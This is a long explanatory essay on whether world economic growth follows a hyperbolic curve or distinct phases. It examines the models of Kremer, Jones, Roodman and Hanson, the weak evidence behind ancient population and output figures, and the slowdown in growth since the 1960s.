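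A more serious problem is that the regions differed in more than size. More than half of Australia is desert, and Kremer needs this fact to explain why Tasmania was about as densely populated as the mainland. A large landmass also has a greater variety of climates, and of plants and animals to domesticate, so it might have produced more technology even if the number of people made no difference. The odds of 1 in 24 apply only if size brings no such advantage, and four regions are too few to separate the possible causes.

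A further difficulty is that technology can only improve in Kremer's equations, but archaeologists have found that the people of Tasmania once made bone tools and later lost the ability. The population of Flinders Island, a much smaller island nearby, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. These cases fit the broader idea that small groups struggle to maintain their knowledge, but a model of them would have to let technology decay as well as grow. Kremer says that such a model could have several steady states and paths to extinction, though he doubts that these matter for the world as a whole.

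The comparison is evidence against theories in which technology advances at the same pace everywhere, and the ranking is in the direction the loop predicts. But the comparison is too small and too confounded to show how large B is.

### Why steady growth is the special case

In the table of difficulty parameters above, growth is steady only when β is exactly 3. Growth accelerates if β is slightly lower and slows forever if it is slightly higher. In lecture notes, Groth sorts Kremer's model into the same three cases and adds that the economy never escapes subsistence in the steady and slowing cases.

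Many economists consider steady growth the natural assumption because the standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in the 1950s, settles into it. Roodman objects that the model does so only because one of its inputs, usually technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. That input's steady growth then drives growth in the rest of the economy.

He then removes that assumption. In his version, people use part of each year's output to increase technology, capital, population, and human capital (education and skills), while natural resources stay fixed. These four inputs also wear out. Suppose they all increase by 1%. Because ideas are nonrival, output can rise by more than 1%, which lets the inputs grow faster the next year, and so on. If research gets hard enough to outweigh this advantage, each round of growth is weaker than the last. Growth stays constant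 only if the two effects cancel exactly, and nothing in the model makes them cancel.

Roodman ran two simulations of such an economy to show how unstable it is. Both started with a population of 1 and small, equal amounts of the other three inputs. With 0.03117 of each, output barely changed for a very long time and then exploded around 1800. With 0.03107, about 0.3% less, the inputs wore out faster than people replaced them, and the economy sank into a poverty trap. Roodman chose the higher starting value to make the explosion come at about that date, so the date is not evidence for the model. The example does show how an economy can be almost static for millennia before exploding.

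### A natural source of steady growth

Jones (1998), in *Population and Ideas*, accepts that steady growth needs a special assumption and looks for the most believable one. He argues that every growth model is linear somewhere, and that steady growth requires something to grow in proportion to its own size. Population is a good candidate because, if birth and death rates don't change, a population twice as large adds twice as many people a year, so its growth rate is constant.

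Put a constant population growth rate, n, into the same idea production function. The growth rate of technology is still δ × P^λ / A^β, and it can be constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. P^λ grows at λ × n, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology, so

growth rate of technology = λ × n / β

With λ at 1, β at 0.5 and a population growing at 1% a year, technology growth settles at 2% a year. Any β above zero gives a steady rate, though the rate itself depends on β. If technology grows faster than the steady rate, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the population looking for them, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, growth picks up.

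This model differs from Kremer's Malthusian one only in what determines the number of people. In Kremer's model, better technology makes the population grow faster, which creates a feedback loop. That loop is missing here because the population grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output, so growth is exponential. Machines that could do research in place of people might restore the loop, because their number would depend on output. The formula also implies that if the population stops growing, technological progress gradually fades out. Jones writes elsewhere that growth in income per person depends on growth in the number of researchers, and ultimately on population growth.

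Kremer estimated the exponents by assuming that B was 1 in the Malthusian past and that the modern economy is on Jones's steady path, with technology improving by 2% a year, population growing by 1% a year and z equal to a third. Only a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6 satisfy both conditions. That β is much lower than the modern estimate of 3.1, so either the data or the assumption of a steady path must be wrong.

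Roodman calls Jones's proposal sensible but doubts that population growth has been constant enough to explain steady growth in income per person. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. World population growth is a better test, since researchers use ideas from other countries, but it has been no steadier. In Kremer's data it was about 0.6% a year in the early nineteenth century, and it has fallen steeply since its peak in the 1960s.

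## How far can the ancient population and output figures be trusted?

Governments only began taking modern censuses in the late eighteenth century, and most countries had none until the nineteenth or later. Every earlier figure for world population or output is an estimate. Kremer, Roodman and several others who fitted growth curves took their estimates from the same few books, so their results can agree and still share the same mistakes.

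### Where the population figures come from

The population figures for the earliest dates come from a series that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960. He estimated that there were 125,000 humans in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The figure for 300,000 BCE comes from multiplying a guess at population density (0.012 people per square kilometre) by a guess at the inhabited area (85 million square kilometres).

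Hanson, an economist fitting his own curves to the same history, called such figures "forty year old speculations" (Hanson 2000). He preferred newer estimates, including one of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman found that the density and area behind that estimate multiply to 9.65 million. He kept Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them, but his preferred estimate of B leaves out everything before 10,000 BCE.

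The main source for population figures from 10,000 BCE onwards is the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases for general readers. The two men were open about their methods: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

Almost everyone else has built on the atlas. Kremer used it for 10,000 BCE to 1900, and Maddison used it for most of his figures before 1500. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, identifies only two serious attempts to estimate world economic growth over the long run, Maddison's and Bradford DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). DeLong took his population figures from Kremer.

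*Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) presents a newer source, the History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), built mainly to map past land use for climate researchers. For years before 1950, HYDE relies largely on McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci. Maddison's figures trace back to McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and according to Roodman, Livi-Bacci appears to have copied the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben's 1979 estimates.

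| Series | Population before 1500 | Income per person before 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones from 10,000 BCE | None |
| Maddison | Mostly McEvedy and Jones, with some revisions | His own estimates, from 1 CE |
| De Long | Kremer | Inferred from population growth |
| HYDE | McEvedy and Jones, Livi-Bacci, Maddison | None |
| Roodman | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones | $400 up to 10,000 BCE, Maddison from 1 CE, gaps filled using population |

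Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date. This agreement offers little reassurance because the estimators copied and adjusted one another's figures. De Long noticed how close the estimates were and warned that this "does not mean that the estimates are correct".

Kremer's figure for the world population in 5000 BCE is 5 million, and HYDE's is 19 million. This difference alone changes the early history of growth, as these average growth rates show.

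| Period | Population growth per year, Kremer's figures | Population growth per year, HYDE |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.0045% | 0.029% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.071% | 0.050% |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.044% | 0.033% |
| 1000–1700 | 0.12% | 0.087% |
| 1700–1900 | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| 1900–2000 | 1.36% | 1.32% |

In Kremer's figures, growth became about sixteen times faster after 5000 BCE, while in HYDE's it less than doubled. The two series agree closely from 1700 onwards.

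Klein Goldewijk and colleagues also published error margins for HYDE of 1% either way for 2000, 5% for 1900, 10% for 1800, 25% for 1700, 50% for 850 and 75% for 1 CE. For 10,000 BCE they give 95% in one place, but their range of under 10,000 to 8.9 million people implies a margin closer to the 100% that Roodman uses. They based these margins partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement, and did not say how likely the true figures are to fall within them.

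The margin of error for 1 CE puts the population anywhere from 58 million to 406 million. If HYDE's figure for 1000 CE is right, the population could have grown by as much as 0.17% a year over the thousand years before it, or shrunk slightly. Published estimates for 1 CE run only from 170 million to 330 million, but they draw on one another, so the wider range is probably a better guide.

### Guinnane's critique of the atlas

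*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021), a working paper that the *Journal of Economic History* published in 2023, examines how McEvedy and Jones produced their numbers and concludes that most of their country figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian, argues that nobody can measure how wrong the guesses are because nobody has the correct figures. Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, summarizes his position a little differently, as a claim that the data are wrong.

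The atlas itself contains many of the admissions he relies on. McEvedy and Jones wrote that there is almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, and nothing to go on for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century. For Burma they cited a 1783 count of houses and colonial censuses starting in 1871, yet gave population figures back to 400 BCE.

They filled the gaps in several ways, and each left traces in the data:

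- They worked backwards from the first census using round numbers. In their figures, England gained 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and another 750,000 by 1700. Later historians, using records of births and deaths, found that England's population fell slightly in the second half of that century.
- They gave similar countries the same history. Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. For 35% of countries, the population exactly doubles between 1 and 1000 CE.
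- They reasoned from the economy to the population. Their early figures for Poland rest on what they called general ideas about likely densities.
- They adjusted the world total to fit a curve. They defended their figure for 1 CE, which is about 100 million below the one for 1000, by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted.

The adjustment for 1 CE is the most worrying for anyone fitting a growth curve, because the shape of the curve helped determine the data. The demographers John Caldwell and Thomas Schindlmayr called this a "dangerous circularity".

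It also affects the population figure for 1 CE, which matters a great deal. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500, which implies an apparent acceleration in growth from about 0.037% a year before 1 CE to 0.061% a year afterwards. If we replace only the figure for 1 CE with HYDE's 232 million, growth is about 0.04% a year in both periods and the acceleration disappears. The AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly noted in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of 1 CE would be enough to remove the difference.

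Rounding adds more error. McEvedy and Jones rounded small populations to the nearest 100,000 and larger ones more coarsely. They estimate that Portugal grew from 900,000 people in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, a rise of 39%, but Guinnane calculates that, because of rounding alone, the true rise could be anywhere from 19% to 58%.

Economists had defended their use of the atlas before Guinnane's paper appeared. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor wrote in 2011 that its data were "unparalleled" and a standard source. Guinnane replies that this only shows they had nothing better. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, who studied the effect of the potato on population growth, argued that random errors in the quantity being explained do not bias a result. Guinnane answers that the errors are not random, since the rounding depends on the size of the population. Nunn and Qian's defence would also fail for growth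 curves, because these use population or output on both sides of the equation, to measure both size and growth.

Most of his critique concerns estimates for individual countries, and world totals should be more reliable. Overestimates for some countries can cancel underestimates for others, and China, India and Europe have better records than most places. But errors cancel only if they are independent. If McEvedy and Jones gave the wrong growth rate to a third of the world's countries, adding up the countries would not remove the error.

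### Turning people into output

A GWP series also requires ancient incomes, for which there is even less evidence. Maddison estimated world income per person for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500, and at shorter intervals after that. His figures involved assumptions. De Long describes an approach Maddison favoured for 1500 to 1820, which assumed that income stayed constant in Asia and Africa and grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and eastern Europe and 0.2% in western Europe.

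Roodman used Maddison's incomes where he could and the subsistence figure of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population between dates with known incomes. In Kremer's figures, the logarithm of population had made about two thirds of its rise between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE by 1000 BCE. The rule therefore gives an income of about $444 in 1000 BCE, between $400 in 10,000 BCE and Maddison's $467 in 1 CE.

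This method goes wrong when a population shrinks. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each, but in Roodman's series average world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Roodman points out this weakness.

Roodman's method may assume what the growth model is meant to test. The model holds that a larger world becomes more productive, and his rule for filling gaps makes a larger world richer by construction. The direct effect is small. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population rose more than fortyfold and income per person by only about a sixth, so almost all the growth in GWP came from population. The rule also can't create acceleration by itself, because if population grew at a constant rate between two known dates, so would GWP. The main problem is that the income figures add no independent evidence. Before 1500,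 the GWP series is roughly the population series multiplied by a number that hardly changes, so it has the same faults as the atlas.

### De Long's million-year series

De Long instead used population growth to estimate early incomes. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He took this to be the Malthusian link between income and population that Kremer's model also assumes, and applied it to Kremer's population figures for earlier periods.

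In his table, income is about $340 when population growth is close to zero, as it was a million years ago. So his method amounts to

income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % per year

Population growth around 1 CE was about 0.055% a year on his smoothed figures, which gives $404.

Roodman objects that the link comes from a century when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions and might not hold for the millennia when those conditions prevailed. The calculation also uses nineteenth- and twentieth-century data in which some of the incomes were themselves filled in, and its smoothing treats a gap of 13 years the same as one of nearly 200.

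Maddison later published his own estimates for these early dates, which provided a test.

| Year | Maddison's income per person | De Long's income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | $467 | $404 |
| 1000 | $453 | $494 |
| 1500 | $566 | $512 |

Maddison has income per person falling slightly in the first millennium and then rising by a quarter by 1500. De Long has it rising by more than a fifth and then barely changing. As a result, GWP growth in De Long's series rises from 0.065% a year before 1000 to 0.10% a year between 1000 and 1500, while in Roodman's, which follows Maddison, it rises from 0.043% to 0.17%. Maddison's figures, like De Long's, are not direct observations, so we can't tell from the comparison which is right, only that careful economists can disagree about whether people became richer or poorer over a thousand years.

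De Long's preferred series also adjusts for new goods. About three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and standard measures of growth don't count the value of having them. He therefore multiplied income growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. With the adjustment, GWP grows 234-fold between 1800 and 2000, compared with 59-fold without it. Roodman left the adjustment out because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, so counting the improvement only after 1800 exaggerates the contrast between the two periods. AI Impacts also left it out but used the rest of the series, which it judged plausible without checking it in depth.

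Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014) reprints De Long's paper with a note in which he writes that it was time to update it because his thinking on a number of issues had changed.

### Newer evidence

Radiocarbon dating offers evidence that doesn't depend on the atlas. Archaeologists can date charcoal, bone and other organic remains by how much radioactive carbon is left in them. If more people leave more remains, the number of finds from a given century is a rough guide to how many people lived then.

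Ben Garfinkel examined several archaeological datasets of this kind for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and argues there that they do little to support a hyperbolic trend. In Christiano's summary, the dates often show isolated bursts of rapid growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and population could have doubled about every 2,000 years on average. That is about 0.035% a year, close to the average in Kremer's series over the same period. But if growth came in bursts, a smooth line between a few widely spaced dates would miss most of the variation.

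Christiano doesn't trust the radiocarbon evidence to track changes in growth. When people take up farming or settle in villages, they leave different kinds and amounts of remains, so the number of finds can rise without population growth. Older remains are also more likely to have decayed, which makes growth look faster than it was. He added that he would like to hear from someone who knows these techniques, so his doubts are not expert opinion.

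The Maddison Project, a group of scholars who have continued Maddison's work, has revised many of his national figures. In its 2020 revision, pre-industrial Europe was richer and grew more slowly than he had thought. The project has done less to update the estimates for the world as a whole. Roodman kept Maddison's 2010 figures as his foundation because the updates available to him did not include new world totals. When Our World in Data updated its widely used world GDP series in July 2026, it still combined the project's 2023 release with Maddison's 2010 file. That series starts in 1 CE, so it does not cover the ten thousand years before then.

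### Slow before 1500, fast after 1800

Even with errors this large, we can safely conclude that growth was far slower before 1500 than after 1800. If the population was 58 million in 1 CE and 740 million in 1700, the low and high ends of HYDE's ranges for those years, it would still have grown by an average of only 0.15% a year, compared with 0.56% in the nineteenth century and 1.3% in the twentieth. Starting from 10,000 people in 10,000 BCE gives an average just under 0.1%.

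Income can't change this conclusion. People need a minimum income to survive, and Maddison's figure for 1500 is only about 40% above Roodman's $400 floor, so there was little room for income to grow in earlier millennia. After 1800, income grew many times over. Guinnane accepts this kind of use of the atlas, and gives the example of a biologist who cited it to argue that long-run population growth was close to zero until fairly recently.

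The shape of the curve between 10,000 BCE and 1500 is unreliable, because errors in the estimates affect growth rates more over shorter periods. An error of a factor of two in a starting population changes the average growth rate by about 0.007 percentage points over 10,000 years, 0.07 points over 1,000 years and 0.7 points over a century. Estimated population growth in the first millennium CE was only about 0.04% a year, so an error of that size could more than double it or turn it into a decline. We therefore can't tell from the data whether growth rose steadily, stayed flat for long stretches or came in bursts.

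### What the errors do to the scale effect

Random errors tend to make estimates of B too low. Suppose a population grows by half in each of two periods, from 100 to 150 to 225. If a historian overestimates the middle figure as 200, growth seems to drop from 100% to 12.5%. If she underestimates it as 120, growth seems to jump from 20% to 88%. Over many periods, such errors create a false link between large populations and slow growth afterwards, which hides some of the scale effect.

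The bias should be modest over the whole record, because GWP has grown more than 40,000-fold since 10,000 BCE and errors of a factor of two or three are small by comparison. These errors matter much more in a study that uses only the data before 1500, when GWP grew less than 200-fold and growth rates were all close to zero.

Systematic errors can bias the estimate of B in either direction. If every figure in a series were too high by the same percentage, growth rates, B and the explosion date would not change. If only the oldest figures were too high, the world economy would really have started out smaller. The same rise in the growth rate would then have been spread over more doublings, so the true B would be lower than the estimate. If the oldest figures were too low, the true B would be higher. The effect is not large. When Roodman shifted all the old figures down by amounts based on HYDE's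 margins, his estimate of B fell from 0.55 to 0.49, and when he shifted them up, it rose to 0.62.

That test moved all the old figures in the same direction, so it doesn't show what happens if one important date is wrong or if the series was smoothed. Smoothed data scatter less around a curve than real history did, which makes any estimate of B look more precise than it is. It is harder to tell which way smoothing would push the estimate. McEvedy and Jones seem to have believed that population grew at a roughly constant rate until the late Middle Ages, which would hide any acceleration before then. But their low figure for 1 CE makes growth look faster after that date than before it, which adds apparent acceleration.

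## Was the acceleration one smooth curve or a few jumps?

The figures before 1500 can't show whether growth rose steadily or in bursts. Growth may instead have been roughly exponential for very long stretches, jumping to a higher rate when people took up farming and again when they built factories. If so, forecasters have no single curve to extend into this century to estimate when growth would explode.

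### Hanson's growth phases

The best-known model of this kind comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Hanson uses De Long's GWP series, with newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE, and treats the world economy as a combination of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. A new economy starts out tiny and hardly affects the total until it has outgrown the old one.

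Hanson estimates that the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years, so they grew about 0.0003% and 0.076% a year. Suppose farming begins as 1% of world output, and world output is the sum of the two economies.

| Years later | Farming's share of output | Growth of the total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 3,200 | 10% | 0.008% |
| 6,100 | 50% | 0.038% |
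| 8,900 | 90% | 0.069% |

The growth rate of the total rises more than sixtyfold, although neither part ever speeds up.

Simple addition did not work well for the industrial revolution. Hanson needed a fourth exponential, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only to slow the change from farming to industry. He preferred a formula with three phases and an adjustable changeover:

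total = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher a makes the change more abrupt, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests the second figure is low because farming and industry helped each other.

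| Phase | When it became the larger part | Doubling time | Doublings of world output | Speed compared with the phase before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BCE (start of the data) | 224,000 years | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | about 4900 BCE | 909 years | 7.6 | about 250 times faster |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 by 2000 | about 140 times faster |

The date of 2020 looks odd because the changeover in this model is so slow that industry had been raising growth for two centuries before its part of the economy matched the older part.

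Hanson then assumed that another phase would resemble the earlier ones. If it were faster than industry by a similar factor, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The arrival date depends on which doublings he counts. If the industrial phase adds as many doublings to world output as hunting or farming did, the next phase should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If he counts only the doublings after industry becomes the larger part of output, the dates are 2067 and 2075. In the December 2000 version, Hanson says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase within a century.

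### Garfinkel's case for a separate industrial revolution

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) tests Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, which would mean a B of about 1 throughout. Garfinkel found almost no support for it. He traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but thinks a one-off change explains that at least as well as Kremer's claim does.

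Fitting the growth equation to the whole record can't show whether the acceleration was smooth or came in jumps, because any lasting rise in the growth rate produces a B above 0. Garfinkel imagines a world with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards. The equation would give this world a B above 0, even though its size has no effect on its growth. He therefore fitted the equation to population data that stopped at earlier dates. B was not clearly above 0 until the data reached about 1750, and with data up to 1700 its likely range was −0.2 to 0.5.

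When Garfinkel gave more weight to estimates covering longer periods, B was clearly positive for most end dates. That result came mainly from one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming was beginning, and it disappeared when he left the interval out. He doesn't rely on any of these results because he thinks many of the underlying figures are close to guesswork.

His positive case comes from economic history:

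- The industrial revolution was local. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, but made almost no technological progress in the same period.
- Farming economies grew in other ways, mostly through new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets. Nearly all their energy came from plants that people ate, burned or fed to animals, which limited how much each person could use.
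- Size explains little of the difference between modern countries. South Korea's growth rate has at times been about ten times North Korea's, because of institutions.

He adds that most prominent economic historians describe some kind of tipping point. In Robert Allen's version, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, while English coal was unusually cheap. Labour-saving machines were therefore worth inventing there first, and organised research later kept growth going.

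Defenders of the smooth curve can attribute Britain's lead to chance, since random shocks matter a great deal in Roodman's model. Garfinkel notes that when Roodman reran it from 10,000 BCE, growth took off before 1 CE in about a quarter of the simulated histories. One reply in the thread suggests that China would probably have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe, a short gap on this scale. Garfinkel answers with estimates that China's industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and its income per person by about a quarter. These estimates are good evidence that China was not about to industrialise in 1840, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened by 2300.

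### Roodman's replies

Roodman's point that B only has to be above 0 came in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, where Garfinkel had mostly tested for a B of 1. Garfinkel agreed and said his document had mixed the two questions in a way that could mislead. His range of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes 1, but it includes 0 and just reaches the value of about 0.5 that Roodman estimates for population over the whole period to 2019. So the data before 1700 are compatible with both sides.

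Roodman's other objection is that any curve fits if the model leaves its errors unspecified, because the errors can be whatever the curve misses. He gives the skyline of Manhattan as an example. To test a curve, we have to specify how the errors arise and then check that the actual errors fit that description. If they are all positive for a century and then all negative, the curve has the wrong shape.

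Hanson's comparison gives his own models an advantage, because each has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has three. The average error was 1.8% for his four exponentials, 1.7% for his three phases and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. He also did not test whether the errors were independent of one another.

Roodman tested his own model this way, calculating for each date where actual GWP fell within the range that the model predicted from the previous date. Most observations were near the middle, but their positions in the range were not random. They rose steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and dropped at every date from 1960 onwards. When he fitted the model just to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of GWP being as high as it was in 1820. He conceded in his comment that "growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic", and put significant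 weight on the possibility that the episodes are all in the past.

The recent slowdown is a problem for Hanson too, as Christiano pointed out. In Hanson's formula, the total grows at the average of the old and new rates when the old and new parts are equal. The formula gives growth of about 5.5% a year for 2020, but actual growth just before the pandemic was about 3%. Some of the gap comes from De Long's adjustment for new goods, which adds about 0.7 points a year to growth after 1800 in the series Hanson used, but the rest is a failed prediction.

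Roodman also thinks that no theory supports adding up exponentials. Taken literally, Hanson's model implies that the seeds of industry already existed two million years ago and took that long to grow large enough to notice. Hanson's model gives output as a function of the date, while the hyperbolic model gives growth as a function of the economy's size and explains that growth by the spread of ideas. Hanson suggests that a new phase might become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, but his equations don't include this.

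Output that grows in phases can also reach infinity in a finite time. In Hanson's figures, output rose about 480-fold and the growth rate about 250-fold between the start of hunting and the start of farming. Between the start of farming and the start of industry, they rose about 190-fold and 140-fold respectively. In the growth equation, both changes imply a B of about 0.9, so Hanson's phases roughly follow a hyperbola in steps. If this pattern continued, each phase would be over a hundred times shorter than the one before, and their lengths would add up to a finite time. After the phase in which output doubles every two weeks, output would double every few hours in the next.

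### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE are very noisy, but thought this should push people back towards their prior, meaning how likely they found each model before seeing the data. He argued that the prior should favour the smooth curve because it has fewer constants. Suppose each constant could take ten equally likely values. A model with three constants then has 1,000 versions, and a model with eight has 100 million. If the two models start out equally likely overall, each version of the larger one starts out 100,000 times less likely than each version of the smaller one, so it has to fit the data much better to make up the difference.

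He also pointed out that people take three exponentials seriously because of a traditional belief in two revolutions, and that belief rests on much the same guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population data. He thought three exponentials fitted terribly after 1500, where the data are best. Hanson's work partly supports this, since a simple sum of three fitted visibly worse and Hanson had to add constants to get a slower changeover.

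Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't follow a neat formula. The figures for 1500 to 1800 are also poor, and the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World an unusual boost. He gives the accounts of economic historians at least as much weight as simplicity. The argument from simplicity seems strong against Hanson's particular formula. It is harder to apply to the looser claim that something changed around 1800, because that claim has no constants to count. The lack of constants also makes the looser claim of little use for forecasting.

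Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. This amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that a Bayesian comparison favours this additive model over exponential growth even when the additive model starts with a low prior. Three breaks in under three centuries look more like jumps than a smooth curve, but they don't match Hanson's single industrial phase. The Bayesian comparison also didn't test the additive model against hyperbolic growth.

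Christiano also suggests that smooth growth in the parts can produce a jump in the total. If a small group grows much faster than everyone else, world growth hardly changes until that group is a large part of the world, and then rises quickly, as in the table of hunters and farmers. In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes made the related point that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming.

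Christiano finds this explanation of a jump convincing for farming but not for industry. Garfinkel lists seven ways in which modern economies differ from earlier ones, including energy, transport, education and finance. Christiano argues that if these changed independently, their combined effect would be gradual, so a jump requires a reason for them to change together. Garfinkel thinks they did change together and influenced one another, but admits that historians' explanations of how this happened are never quite satisfying.

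### Two transitions are a small sample

A smooth curve gives a date, though the date can be poor. Roodman's median explosion year was 2031 using data up to 2000 and 2047 using data up to 2019. Forecasters can check such a forecast against each new year of growth. If growth came in jumps, they have only the spacing of past transitions to go on, and Hanson identifies just two transitions.

Hanson's forecasts show how little we can infer from two transitions about when the next will come. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list post, he expected the next phase within about 50 years, but in a later article, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he expected it within about 70.

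| Version | Arrival of the next phase | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing-list post, 1998 | within about 50 years | one month to four years |
| Four exponentials added together | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 18 days to four years |
| Three phases, counting growth in world output | 1976 or 1996 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Three phases, counting from when industry became the larger part | 2067 or 2075 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

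(Hanson also tried using the growth of animal brains as an earlier phase, which gives later dates, from 2072 to 2162.)

The three-phase model and the four-exponential model fit the same data about equally well, yet their slowest estimates of the next doubling time are two weeks and four years. Hanson refitted both models to data that stopped in 1900. The four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold increase in his data. The three-phase model, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the changeover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the estimated dates of changeovers are less reliable than the estimated growth rates.

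The number of doublings is uncertain too. Hanson starts from a population of about ten thousand people two million years ago, an estimate based on genetic evidence. If the true population was a hundred thousand, the hunting phase lasted 5.6 doublings instead of 8.9.

Christiano's rule of thumb is that each doubling of output brings some chance of acceleration. Hanson's figures contain two jumps in about 26 doublings. At the average growth rate since 2019, the world economy would double about three more times by 2100, which gives about a 21% chance of another jump by then. Because there are only two past jumps, the standard 95% range is wide, from 3% to 58%. The calculation also assumes that jumps depend on the number of doublings. If they depend on the number of years, two jumps in 12,000 years imply a chance of about 1% by 2100. Garfinkel thinks the two past jumps make at least one more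 likelier than not, but his estimate has no deadline. Holden Karnofsky, discussing Garfinkel's critique in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, also thinks the episodic view raises the question of whether a still faster phase is possible.

### How much warning would there be?

On a smooth curve, people would see an explosion coming. With B at 0.55, the world economy would be growing at 5% a year 36 years before the explosion date, at 10% 18 years before and at 30% 6 years before. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* gives a faster example, in which the economy doubles over the five years ending in 2040, then doubles again in two years, one year and six months. Even then, it would grow at about 15% a year for five years before the faster doublings began.

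Jumps could give much less warning than a smooth curve. Hanson worked through a case in which a growth phase with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041. That year it raises the growth rate by 6%, for example from 3% to 3.2%, which would be easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Forecasters might get more warning of a new growth phase by watching parts of the economy instead of total output. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals was doubling about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. In hindsight, that looks like an early sign of the industrial phase. But he also says that many things grow far faster than the economy and almost always slow down when they run into its limits. In 2000, his candidate for the next phase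 was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades, but a quarter of a century later the world economy was growing at only 3.5% a year.

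## Why did the acceleration stop around 1960?

The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, which was ordinary for recent decades but slow compared with the 1960s, when it grew by 5% a year. Growth in population, GWP and income per person all peaked in that decade.

### Growth by decade

The figures up to 2019 come from the yearly series in Roodman. After that, GWP growth comes from the IMF's October estimates. Population growth comes from the World Bank series *Population Growth for World*, published on FRED by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and from the United Nations figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

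| Period | Population growth per year | GWP growth per year | Growth of GWP per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.9% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| 1960–70 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 1970–80 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 1980–90 | 1.7% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 2000–10 | 1.2% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| 2010–19 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| 2019–25 | 0.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 0.8% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

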